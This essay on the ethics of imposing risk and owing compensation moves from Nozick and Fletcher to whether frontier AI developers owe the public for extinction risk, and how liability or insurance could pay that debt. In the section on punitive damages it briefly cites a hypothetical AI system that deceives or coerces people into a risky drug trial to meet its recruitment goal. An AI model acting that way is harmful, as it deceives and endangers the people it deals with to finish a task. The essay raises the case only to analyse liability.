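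*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) argues that both replies, a threshold for risks and a duty to compensate for every infringement, face serious practical problems. It concludes that the problem of paralysis looks fatal to a right against risk unless somebody finds an adequate threshold. This conclusion seems too strong for harms like a car crash, where a court can usually identify the driver. It is more plausible for traffic fumes, because a child with asthma cannot trace an attack to one of the thousands of cars that passed her school.

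### Nozick on crossing boundaries

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her. He asks why we should forbid people to cross it if they compensate her fully. He gives several reasons to think that payment is not always enough, though the hiker's case might suggest that it is.

One of Nozick's objections to letting people cross others' boundaries as long as they pay compensation is that nobody has shown why the person who crosses should receive all the gains from the exchange. Suppose you would let a neighbour hold a party in your garden for $100, and he would pay up to $900. If he had to bargain with you, you would probably get more than $100. If he may simply hold the party and compensate you, he pays $100 and keeps the other $800 of benefit.

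Nozick argues that fear gives the public a reason to forbid some attacks even if the victims are compensated. Someone who hears that a man broke his arm and collected $2,000 might think the man lucky. But if a stranger says, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will give you $2,000," the listener will spend the month afraid. Even if the stranger also compensated his victim for her fear, nobody would compensate the people who were afraid but never attacked. A threat to take someone's car and compensate him fully causes no comparable fear, and Nozick treats acts like this as private wrongs.

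He does not want to forbid every crossing without consent, because people cause accidents and cannot always find the owner in time. He would allow crossings in return for payment when they spread no fear and do a great deal of good, and when getting consent first would be very costly or impossible. He admits that he has no precise principle for identifying these cases, but the hiker's break-in fits the description well, and cabin owners do not live in fear that a freezing stranger will break a window and pay for it.

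Risky acts are harder for him to classify. He considers saying that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm reaches a certain size, but he believes in natural rights, and people who do so usually hold that stealing even a penny violates a right. They have no minimum size for harms that are certain, so it is hard to see how they could justify one for expected harms. He sets out three possible policies:

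- Forbid the risky act, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
- Allow it if the person who does it compensates anyone whose boundary he actually crosses.
- Allow it if he compensates everyone who runs the risk.

Nozick thinks compensating everyone exposed to a risk would be fairer than having people agree to put up with normal risks from each other, because a child who dies under such an agreement never gets the chance to impose similar risks in return. But paying everyone would be enormously cumbersome. In his pollution example, a factory imposes a cost of 20 cents on every person in the United States. With about 340 million people, the total would be $68 million, yet nobody would go to court for 20 cents. He suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public.

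### Paying people for keeping still

If a risk is too great to allow, we may have to pay the person we stop. Nozick's example is a man with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive. He might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and in a society that depends on cars he needs taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick proposes that when people forbid someone to do an ordinary and important thing because he might harm them, they must compensate him for the disadvantage. If he spends $3,000 a year on taxis and the ban protects 10,000 people, covering his fares would cost each of them 30 cents a year.

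Nozick does not extend this compensation to everyone who has to stop doing something dangerous. You owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and residents owe nothing to a manufacturer who wants to use an unusually dangerous process when he has other profitable ones. Stopping puts neither at a disadvantage compared with people in normal circumstances. Nozick recognizes that the distinction depends on how we describe the activity. Almost everyone drives, but almost everyone also has fun, so the roulette player could say he is only having fun in a more dangerous way.

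Nozick holds that we may have a right to stop an epileptic from driving only if we compensate him. This answers a critic who might say that we either have the right and owe him nothing, or lack it and should leave him alone. Thomson's complex right to reimbursement has the same form. Nozick used the principle to argue that a minimal state could forbid people to enforce their own rights by risky methods if it compensated them. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, thinks the argument for the state fails at every step. One can reject that argument and still believe that the people whom a driving ban protects owe something to the driver who has to stop.

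### Risks that people impose on each other

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, proposes a test that could relieve the commuter of most of her debts. A victim has a right to compensation for an injury if it results from a non-reciprocal risk, meaning one greater than, and different in kind from, the risks that the victim imposes on the person who injured her. Two aeroplanes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owner has to pay for a collision unless someone was negligent. But people in their houses pose no danger to the aeroplanes above them, so if an aeroplane crashes into a house, the aeroplane's owner must pay, however carefully the pilot flew.

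Fletcher thinks the same principle explains why American law made people pay for damage by their wild animals but not by ordinary pets. Most households have pets, children or friends who might damage a neighbour's property, so these risks roughly cancel out. He also applies the principle to negligence. Motorists who drive normally impose similar risks on each other, and a careless driver is liable because she imposes a greater risk than they do.

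The test is based on the principle that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with equal security for everyone else. Fletcher does not conclude that we should forbid unequal risks, since society may need aeroplanes and blasting. He calls compensation a "surrogate" for the equal security that people near these activities lose. He contrasts this with the view that people owe nothing for injuries caused by reasonable risks, because society gains from those risks overall. On Fletcher's view, someone who injures another person by running a justified risk usually still has to pay, as the hiker does.

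Fletcher also applies his test to *Vincent*. The ship put the dock at risk without facing a similar risk from it. If two sailors had tied their boats to one buoy in a storm, the risks would have been mutual and neither would have owed the other anything for the scrapes. But this does not explain why the owners of a drifting ship would have owed nothing, since the risk to the dock would have been just as one-sided. Fletcher would probably have to say that the drifting ship's owners had an excuse.

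Fletcher's account of excuses creates a further problem. He thinks compulsion excused a taxi driver from liability after the driver jumped from his moving cab to escape an armed robber, leaving it to roll on near a crowd of pedestrians. But a hiker who breaks a cabin window because she is terrified of freezing to death seems very similar to the taxi driver, so she might owe nothing either. Fletcher adds that an excuse leaves the victim's right intact, and that such victims might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme. If the hiker is excused, then, the cabin owner would have a right to compensation but could not collect it from her.

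The test also works less well for people who cannot take part in the exchange of risks. A blind woman who walks everywhere endangers no motorist, so the drivers who pass her impose a non-reciprocal risk. A driver who injured her would owe her compensation even if he had driven perfectly, which seems right. But the drivers owe her nothing until one of them injures her, even though Fletcher's right is a right to equal security from risk.

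### A million people and one expected death

Whether payment comes before or after the harm often makes little difference. Suppose a company's chemical plant exposes each of a million residents to a one-in-a-million risk of death every year. The risks are independent, so one resident's death makes nobody else's more likely. On average, one resident dies each year. The company could pay everyone in advance for the risk (ex ante compensation) or pay the family of anyone who dies (ex post compensation).

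Economists price the risk using the value of a statistical life. If people typically want $10 to accept a one-in-a-million risk of death, a million of them together want $10 million for risks that add up to one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures the rate at which people exchange money for small changes in risk, not the price of a death. A woman who accepts $10 for a one-in-a-million risk would be very unlikely to accept $10 million to die tomorrow, since she could not spend it, and would probably refuse $5 million for a 50% risk of death.

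At this rate, the company pays each resident $10 in advance, for a total of $10 million a year. If it instead pays $10 million to the family of each person who dies, it pays the same amount on average, but the bill varies from year to year. In a given year, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, a 37 per cent chance that one person does, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do.

Nozick shows how people could turn either arrangement into the other. The residents could pool their $10 payments and give the money to the victims' families. Or, if the company pays only after a death, a resident with no family could get some benefit while alive by selling her claim in advance to a firm that buys many such claims. The firm would pay her at most $10, since the claim has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding $10 million.

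The two arrangements are not equally good for the person who dies. McCarthy's argument for paying afterwards assumes that the payment fully compensates for the harm, which no payment can do for a death. The family could also receive much less than $10 million, because that figure is the value of a statistical life, not the price of a death, and nothing in the calculation requires the company to pay it. If the company paid $250,000 for each death, as the American vaccine programme does, its promise would be worth 25 cents to each resident instead of $10. Nozick suggests that when nobody can compensate for a death, paying everyone who runs the risk may be the next best thing.

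Payment in advance also has a drawback, because the victim's family gets the same $10 as everyone else. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to them. The company can tell every resident beforehand that her risk is tiny and that she has her $10, but this is a poor justification to offer a victim's widow. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that judging by outcomes is a defensible form of contractualism, but admits that it seems to forbid many valuable activities. Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, thinks compensation for the resulting harms could be an important part of a compromise between banning such activities and simply allowing them.

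### When nobody is left to collect

Now suppose that the plant's only danger to residents is a one-in-a-million chance each year of an explosion that would kill all of them, along with everyone who could inherit from them.

| | Independent risks | One explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's yearly risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Total payment in advance | $10 million | $10 million |
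| Chance of no deaths in a year | About 37% | 99.9999% |
| Bill afterwards, at $10 million a death | Usually $0 to $30 million | $0 or $10 trillion |
| Who collects after a death | The victim's family | Nobody |

The explosion does not change the price of the risk, but it makes a promise to pay afterwards worthless. The company could not pay $10 trillion, and everyone owed the money would be dead, so no firm would buy a resident's claim. Pooling would also fail, because $10 million shared among a million dead people is $10 each.

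The promise would also give the company no reason to be careful. A company that had to pay $10 million in advance every year would install a $1 million safety valve that removed the danger. A company that had to pay only the victims' heirs would save nothing by installing it, because it would never have to pay them.

The disagreement about rights therefore matters more here than it did for the commuter. If people have a right only against harm, the company owes nothing before the explosion, and afterwards there is nobody for it to pay. People who hold this view can still say the company ought not to run the plant, but if running it is permissible, the company will never owe a debt that anyone can collect. Fletcher's test has the same result. The risk is plainly non-reciprocal, but under his test compensation is owed only after an injury.

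If people have a right against risk, the company owes each resident something now. McCarthy usually prefers payment after the harm because it is easier to carry out and enforce. Since such payment would be impossible after the explosion, his reasoning supports direct payment in this case. He allows that different rules may apply to different risks.

Direct payment, however, depends on knowing the probability, which is much harder to learn when the danger is a single explosion. If the plant causes deaths independently of one another, ten years of records will show roughly ten deaths, and residents can check the company's figure. With a single explosion, the records will almost certainly show none. They would probably show none even if the real risk were one in a thousand each year, since a plant that dangerous has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a decade safely. At that risk, the company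 would owe each resident $10,000 a year instead of $10, and a resident could not tell from ten years without an explosion which sum was right.

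## Whether permissible AI development would leave a debt

The chemical plant with its single explosion is imaginary, but some of the people who build artificial intelligence think their own work carries a similar danger. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems that anyone can currently build. Their leaders have said that such systems could kill everyone. If developing them is permissible all the same, the hiker's debt suggests that the developers might still owe something to the people they endanger:

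1. Everyone has a claim that others not expose her to a serious risk of death without her consent.
2. Frontier AI developers expose almost everyone to such a risk, and almost nobody has consented.
3. So they infringe almost everyone's claims.
4. Suppose that developing frontier AI is nevertheless permissible.
5. Whoever justifiably infringes a claim, at a cost to its holder, owes the holder compensation.
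6. So the developers owe almost everyone compensation.

Different people defend different parts of this argument, but nobody seems to have published it whole. Step 5 is a version of the compensation thesis. Since AI has not yet caused human extinction, the burden that step 5 requires must be the risk itself. People who believe we have a right only against harm, not against risk, will reject step 1.

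Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, comes closest to making the whole argument in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*. He thinks that risking what belongs to others without being able to cover the loss is a form of "probabilistic theft", and that developers would have to pay each person in advance. But theft is not permissible, so his argument for a debt does not depend on step 4. Häggström (2025) rejects step 4 in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, concluding that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill us all.

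Rejecting step 4 would hardly help the developers, since someone who wrongly endangers others presumably owes them at least as much as someone who does so with good reason. The argument matters most to people who think development is permissible and conclude that nobody is owed anything.

Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first. Häggström accepts that a company cannot do the same with eight billion people, because giving each of them a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. He would accept democratic consent, after elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. But even a perfect American election would leave out about 96 per cent of the people at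 risk. Under a duty to compensate, developers could go ahead without everyone's agreement, as the hiker may ignore the sign on the cabin door, but they would have to pay for doing so.

### How likely the disaster is

In a prospectus published in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, a figure that Häggström traces to a 2023 interview. In September 2026 one of the company's researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill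 all humans"*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on 30 November that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (quoted in The Business Times, *'Beyond our control'*).

A prospectus is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, because companies have legal reasons to list remote dangers. Commentators also disagree about which way the developers' statements are biased. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood public debate with possible future risks to fend off regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays the danger down to make Anthropic look like a normal company.

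Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says that AI researchers in one survey gave a median chance of about 10 per cent that AI kills everyone. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and that control of AI by a few companies is the greater danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites forecasting tournaments that put the chance of a catastrophe, defined as roughly 800 million deaths, at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

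The argument does not depend on the high figures. A 0.01 per cent chance of 800 million deaths is 80,000 expected deaths. For each of eight billion people, that is a risk of about one in 100,000, the same risk Smith would impose on his neighbour by dumping his chemical in the pond. Someone who agrees with LeCun might think the figure is lower still, and could then reject step 2. But anyone who justifies building AI by saying that a 10 per cent risk is worth taking has accepted step 2.

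### What the hiker did not do

The blizzard surprised the hiker, and she broke in once to save her life. AI developers plan the risk years ahead, take it again with each new model, and sell the result. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

On most accounts of the hiker's debt, these differences make a developer's debt larger or easier to justify. Vallentyne holds that a justified infringer owes compensation only for harm she could foresee, and Anthropic has described this harm in its prospectus. A luck egalitarian might ask the owner to share the cost of the hiker's bad luck, but a company that chose its business knowing the danger has not had bad luck. The contractualist idea that hikers can save for accidents applies even better to a company with about $131 billion on hand, Mowshowitz's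 figure for Anthropic. The argument from benefit is also easier to apply to a firm that sells what it makes than to the rescuers.

But the same differences make it harder to see why the developers may go ahead at all. The hiker would otherwise freeze, so she may break into the cabin even if she can never pay for the damage. If a company stopped building AI, its employees would only have to find other jobs, and if it continues, it risks a disaster it could never pay for. A company that continues looks more like Lomasky's thrill-seeker with his forty-three cabins than like the hiker.

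Risk also accumulates over repeated releases. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, says he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for continuing to develop AI, partly because AI might save us from other threats. He calls this number his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after thirty-five releases, and several companies release several models a year.

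Developers can reply that they are responding to an emergency that other people face. Everyone alive will eventually die, and advanced AI might cure many of the causes. Bostrom (2026) says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. If so, developers resemble Thomson's rescuers. But developers differ from a surgeon, who asks a conscious patient for consent, and from the rescuers, who could not have saved the child by waiting.

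Gulf News' *We asked Claude if Anthropic’s AI could be a ‘catastrophic risk’* quotes Amodei as writing in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained an extra year or two for safety research. Suppose that the risk is 10 per cent now and would be 6 per cent after a two-year delay that did little harm. The need for AI might then justify a 6 per cent risk, but not the other 4 points. Similarly, if the hiker burns the owner's antique chair when she could have burned the firewood stacked beside it, she is right to light a fire but still wrongs him by burning the chair. Bostrom would object that people would die during the delay while they waited for the cure, and in many versions of his models the best strategy involves moving quickly.

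Planning and profit therefore strengthen the case for a debt, but they also make the developers' permission narrower than the hiker's. Developers would owe compensation for the risk they could not reasonably avoid, and would act wrongly in imposing the rest. A single company can answer that waiting alone would not have produced the two-year delay, because its rivals would have carried on.

### If someone else would have built it

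Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI, Claude, to behave, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to be among those building it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company's prospectus warns that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures.

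People usually offer this as a reason why the company may build AI, but it could also reduce what the company owes. Let *r* be the risk to each person if the company takes part and *s* the risk if it stays out. If compensation has to make people as well off as they would have been without this company, it owes them only for *r* − *s*. If both are 10 per cent, it owes nothing. If *r* is 10 per cent and *s* is 12 per cent, the company has made everyone safer and again owes nothing.

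Now suppose there are four equally careful developers. The risk is 10 per cent as long as any of them continues, and zero if all four stop. No developer would change the risk by stopping alone, so on this measure all four debts are zero, although together the companies impose a 10 per cent risk of death on everybody.

Courts have faced this problem in cases about fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago and North Western Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive had started one forest fire in Wisconsin, and an unknown person had probably started another. The fires merged and destroyed Kingston's timber, which either fire would have destroyed alone. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made the railway pay for all of it. The judges did not want one wrongdoer to escape liability merely because there was another. They said the result might have been different if the second fire had started naturally or had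 been much larger than the railway's.

The judges had wrongdoers in mind, whereas step 4 assumes that the developers did nothing wrong. But the judges' answer also seems right when no one is at fault. Suppose two hikers reach the cabin together, both justified in breaking a window, and throw stones at the same pane. Either stone would have broken it. It would be absurd if the owner could collect from neither hiker because the other's stone would have broken the pane anyway.

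The exception for natural fires is more useful to the developers. According to Häggström, Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". If AI is as inevitable as a natural fire, whoever builds it first may have made no one worse off. Geary could likewise argue that Surocco's house would have burned anyway, but he had not helped to start the fire, whereas each AI developer contributes to what the others call inevitable. A company may have to take its rivals' plans as given when it decides what to do, but the people at risk do not, because they have the same claim against every rival.

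The defence also assumes that the rivals would have moved just as fast without the company. Häggström recounts that OpenAI's founders started it partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each new company gave the others another competitor to fear. He thinks "someone else will" explains the developers' behaviour without excusing it. He likens their behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both are worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that in November 2026 Altman himself called the race dynamic "a bad thing".

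Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a rival's system would certainly have caused the same disaster six months later, the company that caused it first would still have taken half a year of life from each of eight billion people, a total of four billion years.

Rights theorists who want the victim to be as well off as he would have been "without the infringement" have to decide whose conduct to exclude. The result is *r* − *s* if they exclude only one company's conduct, and the full 10 per cent, divided among the four, if they exclude everybody's. The second reading fits the case of the two stones better. A company that lowers the total risk has a good reason for taking part, as step 4 already allows, but so did the rescuers in the medicine case. However, the drug's owner gained nothing from the rescue, whereas people may be safer because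 a careful company joined the race.

### Whether the benefits already repay people

Perhaps developers have already compensated people, or will do so, with benefits rather than money, much as the casket's owner on the Gravesend barge was compensated for his loss by having his own life saved. Anthropic's prospectus mentions major advances in curing diseases and higher productivity across the economy, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Bostrom argues that, for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

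A much simpler model than his shows how this could be true of some people and not others. Suppose success gives everyone 200 more years of healthy life and failure kills everyone at once. A person who expects to live another *L* years without AI breaks even when the risk of failure is 1 − *L*/200. If she values each year 5 per cent less than the year before, she breaks even at a lower risk.

| Years left without AI | Highest risk worth taking | The same, counting later years for less |
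|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 40 | 80% | 13% |
| 80 | 60% | 1.6% |

At a risk of 10 per cent, everyone in the middle column gains. In the last column the 75-year-old and the 45-year-old still gain, but the small child loses heavily. Bostrom's models include discounting of this kind, and he finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving sooner. But claims belong to individuals, so a gain to the old does not compensate the young. A developer who relies on benefits has to show that they reach each person whose claim it infringed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances.

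Some people would not accept any payment. One commenter on Soares's proposal says he would take a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse an infinite sum if he already had $50 million. Others might want what AI offers but not from someone who imposed it on them. A longer life is worth far more than the price of Lomasky's moustache on the portrait of Kant, but the objection to imposing it seems the same.

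The largest benefits are also only promises, which nobody will keep if the disaster happens. Such promises can still have value, as a lottery ticket does before the draw. But another of Soares's readers points out that a company could then pay with shares of a future it may never reach. It might announce that humanity will get 91 per cent of the universe after superintelligence arrives, instead of 90. On paper the extra 1 per cent is worth more than any premium, but the company has only moved numbers around "on an extremely hypothetical ledger", and people are in as much danger as before. The same reader also sees a difficulty in refusing such payments, because having to pay in cash today might stop a project with a 0.38 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 99 per cent chance of creating a perfect one.

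Benefits that people already enjoy are more certain, but most come through sales. A bakery whose oven might blow up the street does not compensate the neighbours by selling them bread at the usual price. Only the amount by which each neighbour is better off after paying for the bread counts towards the debt, and a neighbour who never eats bread gets nothing. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, observes that a few large technology companies control AI and take most of the profits from it. The claim that AI repays the people it endangers would be stronger if those profits were spread more widely.

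### Who would owe the money

The compensation thesis puts the debt on whoever infringed the claim, most obviously the company that trains and releases the model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts who was responsible for addressing various AI risks. For most risks, they assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make developers alone legally liable for catastrophes, partly because the risk they create is non-reciprocal in Fletcher's sense. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect developers who submit to private oversight from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. That protection is reasonable where a customer deliberately builds a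 weapon, but it leaves the victims to collect from the customer, and there may be no customer to blame if the model itself escapes human control.

When a company pays compensation, some people must bear the loss. The argument from benefit suggests that these should be its investors. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. It points out that the law required the company to warn those buyers, but nobody consulted the rest of the public. The buyers knew of the danger and hoped to profit. But they have no say in how the company is run, as the L.A. Times notes. They can also normally lose no more than they paid for their shares. The seven founders largely control the company. If the debt falls on those who decided to impose the risk, the founders owe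 more than a pension fund that holds the stock.

It is harder to say what employees would owe. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Colleagues who share that opinion and stay can foresee the harm as clearly as the founders can, but they do not choose when to release a model, and a junior engineer is far easier to replace than a whole company. The law usually makes employers pay for ordinary torts their employees commit at work. It seems right to start from that rule here too, but to assign a larger share of the debt to researchers whose advice determines whether a model is judged safe enough to release.

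Users help pay for the next model, but each contributes very little and runs the same risk as everyone else. If they owed compensation, they would mostly be paying one another. The exception is people who never use AI, who resemble Fletcher's householders, living under the flight path but never flying.

The state's debt would come from failing to protect people from a risk rather than from imposing it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. The United States has preferred a voluntary arrangement in which its intelligence agencies screen new models before release, according to TVW, and President Trump has signed orders to limit regulation by individual states. In November Amodei asked for the federal government to have the power to halt development temporarily. A government that could obtain this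 power but chooses not to has a weaker excuse than a company that cannot make its rivals pause.

American taxpayers could spread the cost more easily than any company, but they are among the people at risk, and paying themselves would not compensate them. The other 96 per cent of humanity, who have no vote in American elections, would have a claim against the companies first, like the drug owner's claim against the rescuers. The companies could then argue with their investors, their founders and the government about who should bear the cost.

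## How a debt for AI catastrophe could be paid

Even if everyone agreed about who owed the money, an ordinary lawsuit could not collect it after a large enough disaster. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which are meant to leave the claimant as well off as she would have been without the injury. If AI killed everyone, there would be no claimants. A smaller disaster might leave survivors but no working courts. Even if the courts still worked, the company might be unable to pay. In Noema, the American law professor Gabriel Weil points out that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

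If each life is valued at $10 million, compensation for a million deaths would be $10 trillion. A company with $131 billion, roughly what Anthropic has on hand, could pay 1.3 per cent of that. Lawyers call such a debtor "judgment-proof" because it couldn't pay most of a judgment against it. The company would run out of money after about 13,000 deaths and pay nothing for the other 987,000, which weakens its reasons to be careful.

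Insurance raises the limit only slightly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough for 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Real awards tend to be lower, partly because American courts do not count what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Weil would like to change this, which would raise the award for each death but also bankrupt the company after fewer deaths.

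### Paying for the disaster that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident. He would make them strictly liable, as the law already does with people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite, and require them to carry insurance. According to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil, the required cover would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Courts would add punitive damages to the ordinary award to reflect the larger loss that the company had risked and could never have paid for.

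Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* illustrates this with an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining. The drug makes them ill, and they can sue. The company presumably thought the system was safe at release, and could not have known that it would fail in such a limited way. If releasing it created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would have the company pay a millionth of the damages for extinction, divided among cases like this one. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, at $10 million each, the total owed across those cases would be $80 billion.

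He gives a formula for the punitive damages in any one case:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the amount that the court adds to this plaintiff's award.
- N is the expected loss from disasters too large for anyone to pay for.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is all the harm of an ordinary, payable size that the company should have expected to cause.
- EP is the elasticity of the larger risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against the injury also reduce the larger risk. EA is the average elasticity for all the smaller accidents.

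EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the larger risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the larger risk by 10 per cent.

Suppose that a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, so N is $10 billion. The company should also expect two smaller accidents, which do equal harm and are equally closely tied to the larger risk. Each accounts for half of the ordinary damages and has an elasticity ratio of 1, so each award increases by $10 billion × ½ × 1, or $5 billion. If their elasticities are instead 1 and 0.2, the awards increase by about $8.3 billion and $1.7 billion. Either way, the company should expect to pay an extra $10 billion, which is the expected loss from the larger risk it imposed on others.

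The total is correct only if the average gives more weight to accidents that do more harm and CT is the harm that the company should have expected. In the same post, however, Weil suggests that juries could estimate how much harm the system has actually done. The company would then pay $10 billion if there was at least one accident and nothing if there were none. With two accidents expected, there is about a 14 per cent chance of none, so the company's expected payment would fall to about $8.6 billion.

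A more serious problem arises if smaller accidents are rare. The fewer the company should expect, the larger each award has to be, and at some point the company cannot pay it. The table assumes that accidents happen independently and that the company has $131 billion and no insurance.

| Smaller accidents expected | Added to each award | Chance of at least one | What the company should expect to pay |
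|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5 billion | 86% | $10 billion |
| 0.2 | $50 billion | 18% | $10 billion |
| 0.02 | $500 billion | 2% | $2.6 billion |

A company could therefore cut its expected bill by three-quarters by preventing almost all the small accidents, without making the catastrophe less likely. It would also deprive everyone of the warnings those accidents provide. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might do this and says the formula should therefore give heavy weight to elasticity. That should reduce the reward for preventing accidents that have little to do with the larger risk, but it does not make an award of $500 billion easier to collect.

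### Who would get the money

This would compensate the people at risk very unevenly. A patient whose injury was worth $1 million could receive an additional $5 billion, while eight billion other people who ran the same risk of a catastrophe would get nothing. This is consistent with Weil's aim, which is deterrence. He wants companies to expect to pay for the harm they risk, and it hardly matters for this purpose who receives the money.

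He also considers diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The fund would help the people at risk more than the patient's $5 billion would. By Goodin's distinction, it might even suit them better than cash, since it would replace lost safety with safety rather than with the means to buy something else. But the fund would compensate them only if its research worked, and a company could not count research it should have done anyway as compensation.

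American courts could not easily adopt the plan under current law. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. The word "punitive" would then be misleading, since a developer who acted permissibly does not deserve punishment. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional, and that juries may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. The patient's extra $5 billion would be 5,000 times her ordinary damages, and nearly all of it would be for a danger to other people.

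Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises this constitutional problem and adds that juries' estimates of the larger risk would vary wildly. He suspects that companies would consider it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety research. Weil accepts that the risk is very hard to estimate, but replies in a commentary republished by the Institute for Law & AI that regulators face the same difficulty, since they have to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding what precautions to demand. His plan requires juries' estimates to be unbiased on average, not individually accurate, because companies respond to the payment they expect. This is a good defence of the plan as a deterrent, but a much weaker answer to plaintiffs, since one could receive $50 million and another $5 billion for the same injury.

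### The nuclear model

Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s. American companies were reluctant to build reactors because a bad accident could cost more than they or their insurers could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065. The operator of a large reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they own, in yearly instalments. The insurance and contributions total about $16 billion. For any loss beyond that, Congress has promised only to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary.

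Trout wants a similar arrangement for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses from AI. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable. Victims would then know whom to sue, and insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same disaster. Liability would also be capped. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so people lose nothing if the cap is well above that amount and the company has to insure up to the cap.

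Compulsory insurance would also help with what economists call the winner's curse. If several companies are deciding whether to build a dangerous system, the one that goes furthest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurance would require it to pay a premium based on someone else's estimate. Insurers might also supervise developers. American nuclear insurers pool their money and send engineers to inspect the plants. The nuclear industry also has its own safety institute, which once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by warning the board that managers were ignoring its advice.

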